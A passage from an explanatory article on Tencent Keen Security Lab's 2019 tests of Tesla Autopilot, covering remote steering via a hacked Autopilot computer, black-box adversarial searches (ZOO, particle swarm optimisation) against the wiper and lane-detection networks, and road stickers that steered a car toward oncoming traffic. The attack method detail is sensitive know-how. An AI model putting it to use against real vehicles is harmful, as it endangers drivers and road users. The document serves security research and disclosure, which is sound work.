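# Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 test of fake lane stickers on Tesla Autopilot

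## What was tested, and who tested it?

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported that a few small stickers on the road at an intersection had led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering the car and mistook the stickers for a painted lane line. The lab also tried to keep Autopilot from detecting a real lane line, but succeeded only with patches it judged too conspicuous for a driver to miss.

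Both results come from *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, a white paper (a self-published technical report) that Tencent Keen Security Lab released in 2019. The paper also covers the car's windscreen wipers and power steering.

### Autopilot and its driver

According to the white paper, Autopilot in 2018 included lane centering, adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic), self-parking, lane changes that the driver had to confirm, and summoning the car to and from a garage or parking spot. The stickers misled Autosteer, the function that turned the wheel to keep the car in its lane. Autopilot used cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it detected lane lines with the cameras alone.

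The lab classed Autopilot as Level 2 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE Update (2022) explains that a Level 2 car continuously controls both its speed and its steering, but only under certain conditions, typically free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. The driver monitors the system throughout and handles the rest of the driving. According to SAE's chart, which SAE Update printed alongside, a person using these features is driving, even with feet off the pedals and without steering, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.

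The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to stop it if it heads for the oncoming lane, and Tesla's reply to the lab relied on that point. An intersection is also quite different from free-flowing interstate traffic, but the lab reported that Autosteer was running there.

### Adversarial examples

Autopilot recognised lane lines with a neural network, a program that learns what to look for from many example images rather than from rules written by a person. Such programs can be very accurate on ordinary images and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong output.

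The lab illustrated the idea with a well-known case from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a very faint layer of noise that looked random, but they had chosen each small change to push the network towards a different answer. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon", a kind of ape, with 99.3% confidence.

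That trick requires control over every pixel, which nobody has on a public road. An attacker there has to put an object in front of the camera that keeps working as the distance, angle and light change. The lab could fool the wiper software by editing the camera image inside the computer, but it could not reproduce that pixel-by-pixel noise in front of a real windscreen and had to look for another method.

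MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* called the sticker test an adversarial attack, in the broad sense of manipulating a machine-learning model with a specially crafted input. The label fits in that sense, but less well in the narrower sense of the panda example. The lab described using a computer search to find the most effective alteration for the wipers and for hiding lane lines. For the stickers that imitated a lane line, it described no such search, only small marks in a suitable place.

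### Keen Security Lab and Tesla

By 2019 the lab had been hacking Teslas for three years. It began working on internet-connected cars and household devices in 2015, and in September 2016 it announced in *Car Hacking Research* (2016) that it had remotely taken control of an unmodified Model S running the latest software, both while parked and while moving. The lab's later conference paper, *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*, outlines how the attack entered through Wi-Fi or the cellular connection and passed through several onboard computers to the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands between a car's control units.

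The lab told Tesla about its research before telling the public. Ten days after receiving the research, Tesla sent out an over-the-air update and introduced code signing, which checks that new software comes from the manufacturer before the car accepts it. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla confirmed the patch to Reuters a day after the lab's announcement. Tesla put the risk to customers at "very low", commended the team, and said it planned to pay them under its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, according to a statement Brown quoted at the time in *Chinese Hackers Seized Control of the Tesla Model S*.

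Ten months later, *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported that the lab had found more flaws, bypassed the new code signing, and again gained remote control over the car's internal network. The lab demonstrated the attack on a Model X, and Shen (2017), in *This Tesla Investor's Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X*, wrote that the team could remotely operate the doors, trunk, lights and brakes. Tesla confirmed every bug in the lab's report and patched them over the air that July.

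Neither announcement covered the Autopilot computer, the onboard unit that processes camera images and issues steering commands. *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018), presented in August 2018 at Black Hat, a large computer security conference in the United States, described how the lab had broken into it. The researchers believed this was the first public demonstration of its kind. The paper's table of tested versions lists a Model X 90D with Autopilot software 17.17.4 for this break-in, but the lab's 2019 summary of its own work lists a Model S. Tesla fixed the flaws used in this break-in too.

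Tesla and the lab were on friendly terms by 2019. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* credited the lab's earlier work with leading Tesla to upgrade its software security. South China Morning Post's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws* quoted Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who tweeted "Solid work by Keen, as usual" when the 2019 findings came out. Tesla did not pay a bounty for the 2019 report, but InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* carried a statement in which the company praised the effort and said it looked forward to more from the group.

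The lab's record suggests that it was experienced and understood the car. But that record is of breaking into software, so it is weak evidence of how often a sticker on the road will fool a camera.

### Tencent's stake in Tesla

Tencent, which owns the lab, was a Tesla shareholder. It paid $1.78 billion for a 5% stake in March 2017, according to Fortune's *The Chinese Maker of WeChat Is Now One of Tesla's Biggest Shareholders* (2017), which cites Reuters. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Chinas Tencent backs Tesla with five per cent stake for $1.8bn* (2017) puts the holding at 8,167,544 shares and adds that Tencent would have no say in running the company. Musk nonetheless welcomed Tencent as "an investor and advisor to Tesla" in a tweet reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tencent Purchases 5% Stake In Tesla* (2017).

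How much Tencent still held two years later is less certain. Tesla (2019), in the proxy statement for its annual shareholder meeting, listed everyone it knew to own 5% or more of its stock on 31 December 2018, and Tencent is not on the list. Tencent could have been absent without having sold any shares, because Tesla had issued more stock and Tencent's original 8,167,544 shares would have been about 4.7% of the 172,602,233 then outstanding. Electrek and the South China Morning Post both still described Tencent as a Tesla investor or shareholder when the sticker test became news.

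If Tencent's stake in Tesla affected the research, it would probably have made the lab gentler on Tesla, since Tencent stood to lose from a falling share price. But a striking demonstration also improves a security team's reputation, which gave the lab a reason to be harsher. There is no sign that either incentive changed what the lab reported. The lab's 2016 hack came before Tencent invested, and the lab kept publishing flaws afterward.

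### The test car and the three findings

The white paper lists one research target, a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The hardware number refers to the generation of the Autopilot computer, which in this car was a heavily customised Nvidia driving computer. The software number matters more for interpreting the results, because Tesla changes how its cars behave through updates, so the lab's findings on 2018.6.1 may not hold for earlier or later releases.

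The lab claimed it could turn on this car's automatic wipers in dry conditions by showing the camera a specially made image on a screen. It also claimed it could steer the car into the oncoming lane by making minor changes to the road surface, and take over the steering from a distance with a wireless video game controller.

The gamepad finding is a conventional hack that builds on the Black Hat work and doesn't involve fooling a camera. Normally, the Autopilot computer decides on a steering angle and sends it as a message to the electric power steering, which turns the wheels. The lab first gained root access to the Autopilot computer, which gave it an administrator's unrestricted control. It also had to get past the safeguards Tesla had put on the steering messages, such as a running counter and a second, redundant network. The gamepad then sent its signals to a mobile device over Bluetooth,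 the Autopilot computer fetched them from that device over 3G or Wi-Fi, and the car steered accordingly.

How much control this gave depended on what the car was doing:

- While the car was parked, the lab could turn the steering without limits.
- Just after a shift from Reverse to Drive, it could steer at around 8 km/h, apparently because the Autopilot computer took the car to be parking itself.
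- With adaptive cruise control on and the car at high speed, it could again steer without limits.
- With adaptive cruise control off, it could still take over the steering "by one chance", a phrase that the lab did not explain.

In the web summary that accompanied the white paper, dated 29 March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab stated that the gamepad worked even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. Taken by itself, this is the most alarming of the three findings, because it lets a stranger steer the car. It is also the easiest to repair, because it depended on a specific software flaw. According to the white paper, Tesla's release 2018.24 closed the flaw that had given the lab root access, well before the findings became public. Tesla said that it had addressed the main vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research.

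### What the stickers did not require

The lab did not have to hack the car for the stickers to work. The white paper describes both a break-in and the sticker test, but it states that the wiper and lane attacks "do NOT need to root the target Tesla vehicle first."

Root access gave the lab full control of the Autopilot computer, so it could take the software apart to see how it handled an image and watch the programs while they ran. It could also replace the camera's picture with its own and read the neural network's output, which let the researchers test markings on a screen before putting anything on the ground. Repeating the final step requires none of this, because the stickers reach the car through its camera, as real paint does, and the car's own software responds to them as designed.

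Release 2018.24 closed off the lab's access to the Autopilot computer, access the lab had used to steer the car with a gamepad. That fix did not change what the neural network recognises as a lane line. Only a change to the lane recognition, or to how the car acts on it, could stop the fake lane stickers from working.

The lab listed only one car, whose software it had spent months studying, and did not state whether that software was unmodified when the car drove through the intersection. Nothing about the sticker test suggests that this would have mattered, since the lab did not need to alter anything for the stickers to be visible. But the white paper reports no run on a second car, so the claim that an unmodified Tesla would have done the same rests on the lab's word and on inference from how the test was set up.

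## How did the car find its lane in 2018?

With software version 2018.6.1, the car found its lane using a single front camera. A neural network marked the parts of each picture that looked like painted lines, and ordinary code turned those marks into lane lines on a map of the car's surroundings. A controller then used that map to steer the car.

Tesla's software is closed source, so this account relies on reverse engineering, in which researchers worked out what the program did from its compiled files and from watching it run. Tencent Keen Security Lab did this for its 2019 white paper. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) did it again for *Too Good to Be Safe*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, using the same car model with the same Autopilot hardware and software, and explained their method in more detail. Five of the eight authors listed the lab as an affiliation, so the two accounts are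 not independent.

### From the camera to the network

The car had three forward-facing cameras: a wide-angle "fisheye", a "main" camera and a "narrow" one with a smaller field of view. Each took pictures 1280 pixels wide and 960 high, and the computer stored each pixel's brightness as a 16-bit number, which allows 65,536 levels.

A program named "vision" processed these pictures. It first cut a few lines from the edges of the frame. The lab assumed that these lines held only adjustment and diagnostic data. It based this on the data sheet of a similar sensor, which might not have been the one Tesla used.

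The software then applied tone mapping, which compressed the image's range of brightness because the neural network accepted a smaller range than the camera recorded. The tone-mapping code produced several versions of the picture, including a range-compressed one and one that seemed to pick out edges. The lab couldn't get the results of a third, which it thought might be a smoothed version.

### One network with many outputs

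The lab was surprised to find that a single large neural network did most of the perception work. Lane detection was one of its many outputs. Tesla has described its later networks similarly. In a talk covered by InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch*, Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, called them "hydranets" because many heads share one body. In a presentation transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*, Tesla explained that this design saves computation in the car because the tasks share most of the processing.

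The lane output, or lane image, was a grid of 416 rows and 640 columns. Each value was a 32-bit number measuring how strongly that point looked like part of a lane line, so a clear painted line appeared as a bright streak on a dark background. The image showed where lines probably were, but the computer did not yet have a list of lanes.

Jimmy_d, a Tesla owner who studied the software, independently described a similar design in a forum post, *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*. The post compared Tesla's version 9 software with version 8, the generation that included 2018.6.1. Electrek described him as a deep learning expert with access to the software. According to his post, the version 8 network took in one 640 by 416 pixel frame at a time, and normal driving used only the main and narrow cameras. If that holds for 2018.6.1, the network worked from a cropped picture at half the camera's resolution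 and processed each frame without information about how anything had moved since the last one.

### From the lane image to the steering wheel

Ordinary code then turned the lane image into lines that the rest of the system could use. The lab listed six steps:

1. Blur the edges in the lane image.
2. Add a mask on the edges of the lanes.
3. Search for lines along a virtual grid.
4. Place control points along each line. The lab compared this to SVG, a file format for drawings that stores a curve as a few points instead of as pixels.
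5. Process the lines further and throw out false positives, which are detections of lines that don't exist.
6. Collect the remaining lines and decide what type each one is.

The fifth step is the obvious place to catch a fake lane line, but the lab did not explain how the software distinguished false positives from real lines.

The software passed the surviving lines to functions such as lane departure warning and to a map that the car built from camera data as it drove. The lab called this an "HD-Map", a term that usually means a detailed map prepared in advance. Karpathy said in his talk that Tesla did not use maps of that kind. The software also recorded road shoulders and a history of recent lanes, so the car had some memory even though the network probably had none. Strict checks on some of the map's parameters guarded against incorrect detections, but the lab did not list what those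 checks tested.

The software converted pixel positions in the camera's picture into distances in metres for the map, using calibration values for the lens and for the camera's position on the car. One function involved had "flat world distance" in its name, which suggests that the conversion treated the road as flat.

The controller located the car on this map and determined what the car should do. Most of its code was for strategic decisions and was unrelated to vision. The controller sent instructions to the power steering through a coprocessor that the lab called LB, for "lizard brain".

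The lab reasoned that the controller never dealt with the sensors directly, so anyone who could change what the camera saw could change the car's path without knowing how the controller worked. The lab therefore did not analyze the controller itself.

### Reading and replacing the images

Jing and colleagues needed to see the picture that went into lane detection and the lane image that came out. Both passed through the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that ran the neural network, but nothing in that memory was labelled, so they located the two images by size.

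The Keen Lab researchers knew the camera's resolution from hardware documentation, but not how many bits it used per pixel. They calculated the size of an image at every depth from 1 to 32 bits, then watched the data that the program copied into GPU memory. Of the 32 sizes, only 2,457,600 bytes appeared, which is 1280 × 960 pixels at 16 bits each.

Keen Lab had a file from the car that described the network's layers, including the size of each output. The lane image was a grid of 640 × 416 values at 32 bits each, which takes up 1,064,960 bytes. The researchers monitored the 77 places where the program reserved GPU memory and found the one that reserved exactly this amount. To find out when the lane image was ready, they saved the contents of that memory after each of 75 candidate GPU calculations and displayed them as a picture. The function that produced a recognisable lane image had "lane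 detection" in its name.

Once the researchers had located these two points, they could run image tests, which altered only the picture inside the computer. Tencent Keen Security Lab swapped in its own picture at the tone-mapping stage and read the lane image a moment later. The researchers could observe what went in and what came out, but not how one led to the other.

The researchers could see the layout of the network's layers in the car's files. But Tesla had converted the network's calculations from 32-bit decimal numbers to 8-bit whole numbers to make it run faster, and some layers were Tesla's own designs, which existed only as compiled GPU code. The lab gave these reasons for treating the wiper network as a black box, and it treated lane detection the same way. Jing and colleagues added that the GPU's instruction set was proprietary and undocumented.

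This ruled out the method behind the panda example, which requires enough access to a network to calculate how each pixel affects the output. Without that access, a researcher has to alter the picture and see how the output changes. In the wiper experiments, each trial took at least a second, because the lab had to upload a picture to the car and wait for the result. At that speed, testing all 1,228,800 pixels of one picture one at a time would take about two weeks, so the researchers needed a search method that required far fewer trials.

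### The camera-covering check

The GPU memory contained pictures from all three front cameras, and it wasn't obvious which of them the lane image came from. Jing and colleagues settled this by covering the cameras. They stopped the car in front of an obvious lane line, so that the lane image would show a solid line, and compared the results:

- With one camera uncovered, the line appeared only if it was the main camera.
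- With two cameras uncovered, the result was the same, and the lane image was identical to the one from the main camera alone.
- With all three uncovered, the lane image was again identical.

Keen Lab concluded that lane detection used only the main camera. The evidence for this is among the firmest about the system, because it does not depend on reading the compiled code correctly. But it covers only the lane image. The lab's diagram shows the narrow camera feeding a network of the same design, and that camera may have contributed to other tasks, such as tracking cars.

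Lane detection relied on a single camera, which made it easier to fool. A marking only had to look like a line from that camera's viewpoint.

### Matching a lane line to a place on the road

The lane image was smaller than the camera picture and had a different shape, so the same point had different coordinates in each. The lab worked out the conversion by experiment. It added 48 blank rows above the lane image and 16 below, which raised the height from 416 rows to 480, and then doubled the height and width to get 960 rows and 1280 columns.

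For example, a point at row 200, column 100 of the lane image moves down to row 248 when the blank rows are added on top, and its column stays at 100. Doubling both numbers puts it at row 496, column 200 of the camera picture. The rows at the bottom do not move the point, but without them the enlarged image would be too short.

The blank rows also show which part of the view the lane image left out. When their counts are doubled to match the camera picture, they cover its top 96 and bottom 32 rows. The 832 rows in between are twice 416, which fits Jimmy_d's figure for the network's input size.

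With this conversion, the lab could find the pixels behind a detected line and concentrate its changes there. To turn a change on the screen into a marking on the ground, the researchers also had to relate the picture to the road. Jing and colleagues corrected the distortion from the lens and then used the pinhole camera model, the standard geometry for how a camera flattens a scene:

$$u = F_x \frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = c_y - F_y \frac{Y}{Z}$$

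$X$ is a point's distance to the side of the camera, $Y$ is its height relative to the camera, and $Z$ is its distance ahead. The results, $u$ and $v$, are the point's column and row in the picture. $F_x$ and $F_y$ come from calibrating the camera, and $c_x$ and $c_y$ mark the centre of the picture.

Dividing by $Z$ makes a sticker's position in the image depend on its distance ahead of the car. A sticker 2 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead gives $X/Z = 0.2$. At 20 metres ahead the ratio is 0.1, so the sticker appears half as far from the centre column. Its image therefore moves outward and grows as the car approaches, and a marking on the road has to look like a lane line throughout that change.

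### How reliable is this reconstruction?

The researchers measured the two images by reading their sizes from the system's memory, and they could change the picture and watch the lane image respond. The lab made clear that it was guessing at the purpose of the discarded lines and the exact type of camera sensor. It worked out the order of the processing steps by reading compiled code, which is better evidence than a guess but easier to get wrong than a measurement.

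The lab warned that it could not promise its reconstruction matched Tesla's original design, partly because Tesla had stripped the program of many of the labels that help people read compiled code. The software also kept much of its vision data in a single structure of more than 400 megabytes, which the lab did not try to document in full.

The reconstruction also describes a design that Tesla soon replaced. Release 2018.10.4 brought a new vision system intended to recognise poor and faded lane markings better, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, which summarised findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. In that crash, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the highway and an exit ramp, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial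 Driving Automation* (2020).

Jimmy_d found that version 9 used a single network for all eight cameras. The network took in the front cameras' images at full resolution and processed two frames together, which would let it detect motion. Tesla had made these changes by the time the lab published its findings in March 2019.

### Steering by the camera alone

After its road test with the stickers, the lab concluded that the car's driving decisions depended only on the lanes its camera recognised. In their conference slides, Jing and colleagues likewise described how the camera takes a picture, the software finds lanes in it, and the car acts on the result. The car's radar and ultrasonic sensors could in principle have shown that a detected lane made no sense, but the lab found no sign that they did.

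The lab had not taken the controller apart, so it based this conclusion on how the car behaved, not on the code that made the decision. The word "only" may also be too strong for everything the controller did, because it received information about other cars and objects as well. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that nothing else on the car corrected the camera's lane result when it was wrong. A false line that got through the filters could steer the car as a real one would, even towards a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

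## Could markings hide a real lane line from the car?

Patches on the road hid a real lane line from the car, but only when the patches were conspicuous. Tencent Keen Security Lab used a computer search to look for suitable changes. It had first developed this method on the windscreen wipers, an easier target.

### The wiper test

Traditional automatic wipers use an optical sensor, which receives less reflected light when raindrops hit the windscreen. Tesla used the fisheye camera instead. A separate neural network estimated the probability that the windscreen was wet from the camera's image. Ordinary code then set the wiper speed from that estimate, the driver's sensitivity setting and a few other conditions.

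Tencent Keen Security Lab considered the wipers a good place to start because they had little to do with tracking objects or planning a path. The researchers could swap in a picture and immediately tell from one number, which they called the "rainy score", whether they were closer to turning on the wipers of a dry car. They gave 0.25 as an example of a successful score.

The lab treated the network as a black box, so it first tried published attacks that use only a network's inputs and outputs. One of these was ZOO, which estimates the network's gradient, a list of how strongly each pixel affects the output. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, explained, an attacker can estimate the effect of pixel $i$ by making it slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the results:

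$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x$ is the picture, $h$ is the small change, and $e_i$ restricts that change to pixel $i$. Estimating the gradient this way takes two trials per pixel. At one second per trial, one gradient for a picture from the car's camera would take about four weeks, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

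Chen and colleagues knew that full gradients were impractical, so ZOO updates small batches of pixels and tries the important ones first. It still averages 1,280,000 trials per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, according to *They Might NOT Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019). At one trial per second, that would take about 15 days.

The lab also tried a substitute attack, in which researchers train their own copy of a network on the original's outputs. Because they can see inside the copy, they can calculate adversarial examples for it and then check whether these fool the original too. The lab also rejected this as too slow, because the outputs had to come from the car.

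The substitute attack may have been unreliable as well as slow. In the comparison by Mosli and colleagues, one such attack needed just 4,650 trials, which would take under an hour and a half on the car, but it fooled the original network on only 33% of one set of small test images and 25% of another.

### Particle swarm optimisation

The lab then used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient. It starts with a group of random guesses, called particles, and repeatedly moves them towards the best guesses so far.

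For the wipers, each particle was a layer of noise the same size as the picture, with every value below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. The lab used 50 particles and searched as follows:

1. Add each particle's noise to the original picture, upload the result to the car and read the rain score.
2. Note the best noise that each particle has had so far, and the best that any particle has had.
3. Move every particle in a direction that combines the two.
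4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Jing and colleagues gave a standard formula for the third step when they used the same method on lane detection. For a single value in the noise, it is:

$$v_{\text{new}} = w v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + v_{\text{new}}$$

Here $x$ is the current value, $v$ is how far it moved last time, $p$ is the value in the particle's own best noise, and $g$ is the value in the swarm's best noise. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight each part, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that add variety to the search.

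Jing and colleagues set $w$ to 0.3 and both other constants to 1. Suppose a pixel's noise is 200 now, 300 in the particle's own best so far, and 500 in the swarm's best. If the particle has not moved before and both random numbers are 0.5, the noise rises by 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200, to 400.

The length of each round depends on the number of particles, not the number of pixels in the picture. With 50 particles, a round took at least 50 seconds on the car. Mosli and colleagues later found a similar advantage on ImageNet, where their version of the method averaged 2,833 trials per picture, which would take about 47 minutes at the car's rate of about one trial per second. Their version fooled the network on 82% of pictures, compared with 89% for ZOO, and its changes were about three times as large.

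One run of the lab's search altered a picture so that its rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original by eye. When they uploaded the altered picture to the car with the automatic wipers on, the wipers started working very fast. The lab did not report how many rounds the run took or how many other runs succeeded.

### From the computer to a television screen

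The lab confined the noise to a patch within the picture to get closer to something an attacker could place outside the car. This lowered the rain score but kept it above the threshold. The researchers still found it hard to reproduce the patch's shape and brightness in front of a real camera.

To avoid having to convert a digital result into a physical one, the researchers put a television in front of the car and ran the search through its camera. The screen showed an image, the fisheye camera captured it, and the car's network scored the result, which guided the choice of the next image. Any image that scored well had therefore already worked through the real lens.

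Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, which the lab attributed to the camera's limited resolution. The researchers had more success with Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that can resemble stone, water or cells. They reported that the final image had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, Tesla objected that the television stood directly in front of the windscreen, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". The lab had suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or the advertising displays on the back of taxis, but it reported testing neither. Tesla's objection is fair for the test the lab ran, but the experiment does show that an image outside the car can fool one of its camera functions. The lab next tried to fool lane detection.

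### Hiding a lane line on the computer

Lane detection was a harder target than the wiper network. The wiper network gave a single score for water in the whole picture, so noise almost anywhere might help raise it. The lane image had 266,240 values, and hiding a line meant suppressing a streak of them.

The researchers wanted unobtrusive markings that would stop the car from recognising a lane line that was still in plain view. They ruled out covering the line or interfering with the camera, which they called a "blinding attack". A camera can't detect a line it can't see, so this would have revealed nothing about the software. They also thought it would be difficult to disable the camera of a moving car.

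The researchers took pictures with the car's own camera and altered them inside the Autopilot computer. They write in the white paper that they used "a variety of optimization algorithms" but don't name them, so particle swarm optimisation may have been only one of several. Most of a picture is irrelevant to a given lane line, so they changed only the line and the area around it.

They also gave the changes a definite size and shape and corrected them for perspective. A rectangular patch on the road does not appear rectangular in the camera image. If its near edge is 10 metres away and its far edge is 12, the far edge appears 83% as wide. Without this correction, the search could produce a shape that no flat rectangle on the road would have in the image.

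The lab showed three altered pictures, all aimed at the left lane line:

- Strong noise on the line made it disappear from the lane image.
- Weaker noise on the line left the result almost the same as for the original picture.
- Patches around the line were the lab's other example of a successful attack, and it used them as the model for its road test.

Weak noise failed to hide the lane line, even though a change that people could hardly see was enough to fool the network in the wiper test. The white paper gives no figures for how strong either kind of noise was, so it is unclear how much noise it would take to hide the line.

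The researchers took these results from a blurred version of the lane image, before the software had filtered out false lines. The image tests therefore measured the neural network and very little of the later code. The road test covered more of that code, because the researchers could check what the car displayed to the driver.

### The road test

The lab placed physical patches on the ground around a lane line, in the pattern from the image test. The car's central display then showed only the right lane line. The patches had hidden the left one, even though it was still painted on the road.

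This was the smallest change the lab had made, but the researchers still considered the patches "too conspicuous" and likely to alert the driver. The test failed by their own standard, because they had wanted unobtrusive markings.

The white paper does not state whether the car was moving or whether Autosteer was on, and it describes no effect on the steering. With a line missing from the display, the car might have followed the remaining line, relied for a while on its record of recent lanes, or returned control to the driver.

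In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) evaluated four major types of lane detection under physical attacks, first with the usual accuracy scores and then in driving scenarios. The usual scores did not reflect how robust each type was when guiding a car. These results do not show how Tesla's software would have behaved, but they make the display a poor basis for predicting where the car would go.

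### Was lane detection really robust?

The lab concluded that the car's lane recognition had "good robustness" in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow, sand or dust. It also concluded that an attacker would find it difficult to use unobtrusive markings to disable lane recognition on a moving Tesla.

A skilled team with full access to the Autopilot computer tried and failed to hide a lane line discreetly, which is some evidence that doing so is hard. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the team searched, and the white paper doesn't report success rates or the number of pictures, search runs or road trials. It also doesn't give the size of the patches, and the lab reported no test of whether drivers would notice them.

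Even a thorough search could have missed a way to hide the line. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a 2022 paper on testing defences, points out that when an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. It proposes running the same attack on a version of the system that researchers have built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

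The lab partly checked its method when it erased the line with strong noise, which showed that its setup could detect a successful attack. But this did not show that its search would have found a small, discreet patch if one had existed. To test that, the lab would have needed a lane detector that it knew such a patch could fool.

Claims of robustness had a poor record when the lab made this one. A month earlier, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had warned that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences against adversarial examples. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that researchers later found 13 defences to be less robust than claimed, all of them published after testing guidelines had appeared. The comparison is loose, because these were mostly academic defences and Tesla's network was a commercial product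 that the lab had not built. It still suggests that a short, unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a network is robust.

Slow trials and the lack of gradients also limited the lab's attack. Particle swarm optimisation handles those conditions well, but Mosli and colleagues note that it tends to find good solutions quickly without necessarily finding the best one. Someone who could run Tesla's network on a faster computer could test far more patches in the same time.

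Jing and colleagues later showed that the choice of search method matters a lot on this network. They wanted to create a false lane line with the least visible marking, so they scored each marking by dividing the strength of the false line by the visibility of the marking. Optimising one dimension of the marking at a time produced a score of 369 after 1,262 trials, while particle swarm optimisation, which adjusted the dimensions together, produced 450 after 87. Hiding a line is a different task, but the search method could matter there too, and the smallest patches the lab tried may not be the smallest that work.

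In 2021, Jing and colleagues listed two untested kinds of marking as future work: dark markings that cover part of a real line, and added markings that change its shape. Their team included members of Keen Lab, so at least some of the lab's researchers still saw attacks on real lines as an open question two years after the white paper.

An attacker might also tamper with a network before it reaches the car. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a "lane disappearance attack", in which someone corrupts the training images so that the network fails to detect any lane lines whenever a chosen object is in view. That attack requires access to the training data, so it doesn't show whether markings alone could have hidden a line from this Tesla.

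### Why was the line so hard to hide?

The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. A network trained this way should be able to recognise a line even when something disturbs part of it. The lab offered no evidence about Tesla's training data.

Later work modestly supports the lab's explanation but doesn't confirm it. *LanEvil* (2024), which studies how shadows, reflections and similar effects mislead lane detection, proposes a defence that uses hard examples and reports a 3.76% improvement in robustness under illumination effects. That gain is small, and illumination effects are a different kind of disturbance from road markings.

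The network may also have reported lines on very little evidence. Jing and colleagues called it over-sensitive because it reported small markings as lane lines. A network like that would rarely miss a clearly painted line, whether or not Tesla had trained it on damaged ones, but it would also be more likely to report lines that did not exist. The lab had reasoned similarly in 2019. After finding a real line so hard to hide, it asked whether the car would mistake a few inconspicuous marks for a lane line.

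## How did a few stickers lead the car into the oncoming lane?

The stickers filled a gap where the road had no lane lines. As the car crossed an intersection, its software treated them as the continuation of the lane's right-hand line, so the car followed them to the left. Around the middle of the intersection, the software began treating the road's real centre line as the right-hand line, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

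### From hiding a line to faking one

Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that software which readily accepts damaged lines will also accept marks that aren't lines. There is a general reason to suspect this. A lane detector can miss a real line or report one that doesn't exist, and reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other. For example, the software might score each candidate and report a line whenever the score passes a cut-off. A clean line might score 0.9, a badly worn one 0.4 and a row of paint spots 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software misses the worn line. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 lets it find that line, but it then reports the paint spots too.

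A cut-off of 0.35 would separate the two in this example, but someone who places marks on purpose can keep adjusting them until they score above 0.4. Dashed lines make the problem harder because they are already rows of separate marks that the software has to join up to follow the lane.

Training can ease this conflict if the examples include both damaged lines and marks that only look like lines. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many damaged lines, but it did not discuss whether Tesla had also included lookalikes.

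### Three squares in a picture

The lab's researchers began by painting three tiny squares into a picture from the car's camera. They reported that the vision software recognised the squares as a lane line "with a high degree of confidence", but gave no number for it. They also did not report the size of the squares or how many other arrangements they had tried.

Nor did the lab explain why three squares were enough, but perspective probably helped. For a camera at height $h$ above flat ground, the pinhole model gives the number of picture rows that a gap between two marks takes up:

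$$\Delta v = F_y h \left(\frac{1}{Z_1} - \frac{1}{Z_2}\right)$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the distances from the camera to the near and far ends of the gap. For a 1-metre gap that starts 10 metres ahead, the bracket is 1/10 − 1/11, or about 0.0091, and for the same gap 20 metres ahead, it is about 0.0024. Doubling the distance halves the apparent width of the marks but shrinks the apparent gaps between them to about a quarter. From far away, the separate squares look more like a continuous streak, and the blurring that the software applied to the lane image could have joined them further.

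In the lane-hiding tests, the lab took its results from the lane image as it was before the software filtered out false lines. If it did the same here, the image test showed only that the network detected the squares as a lane line. On a real road, a fake line also had to get past the filter and affect the steering.

### The road test, step by step

For the road test, the researchers put small stickers on the ground in an intersection to try to guide the car, with Autosteer on, into the oncoming lane. The lane lines stopped at the intersection and resumed on the far side. Traffic kept to the right, so the centre line was on the car's left, with the oncoming lane beyond it.

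The lab's description is hard to follow because it uses "lane" for a line as well as for the space between lines. Its "real left lane" opposite the intersection is the centre line on the far side, which should have been on the car's left. With the terms untangled, the lab's account runs as follows:

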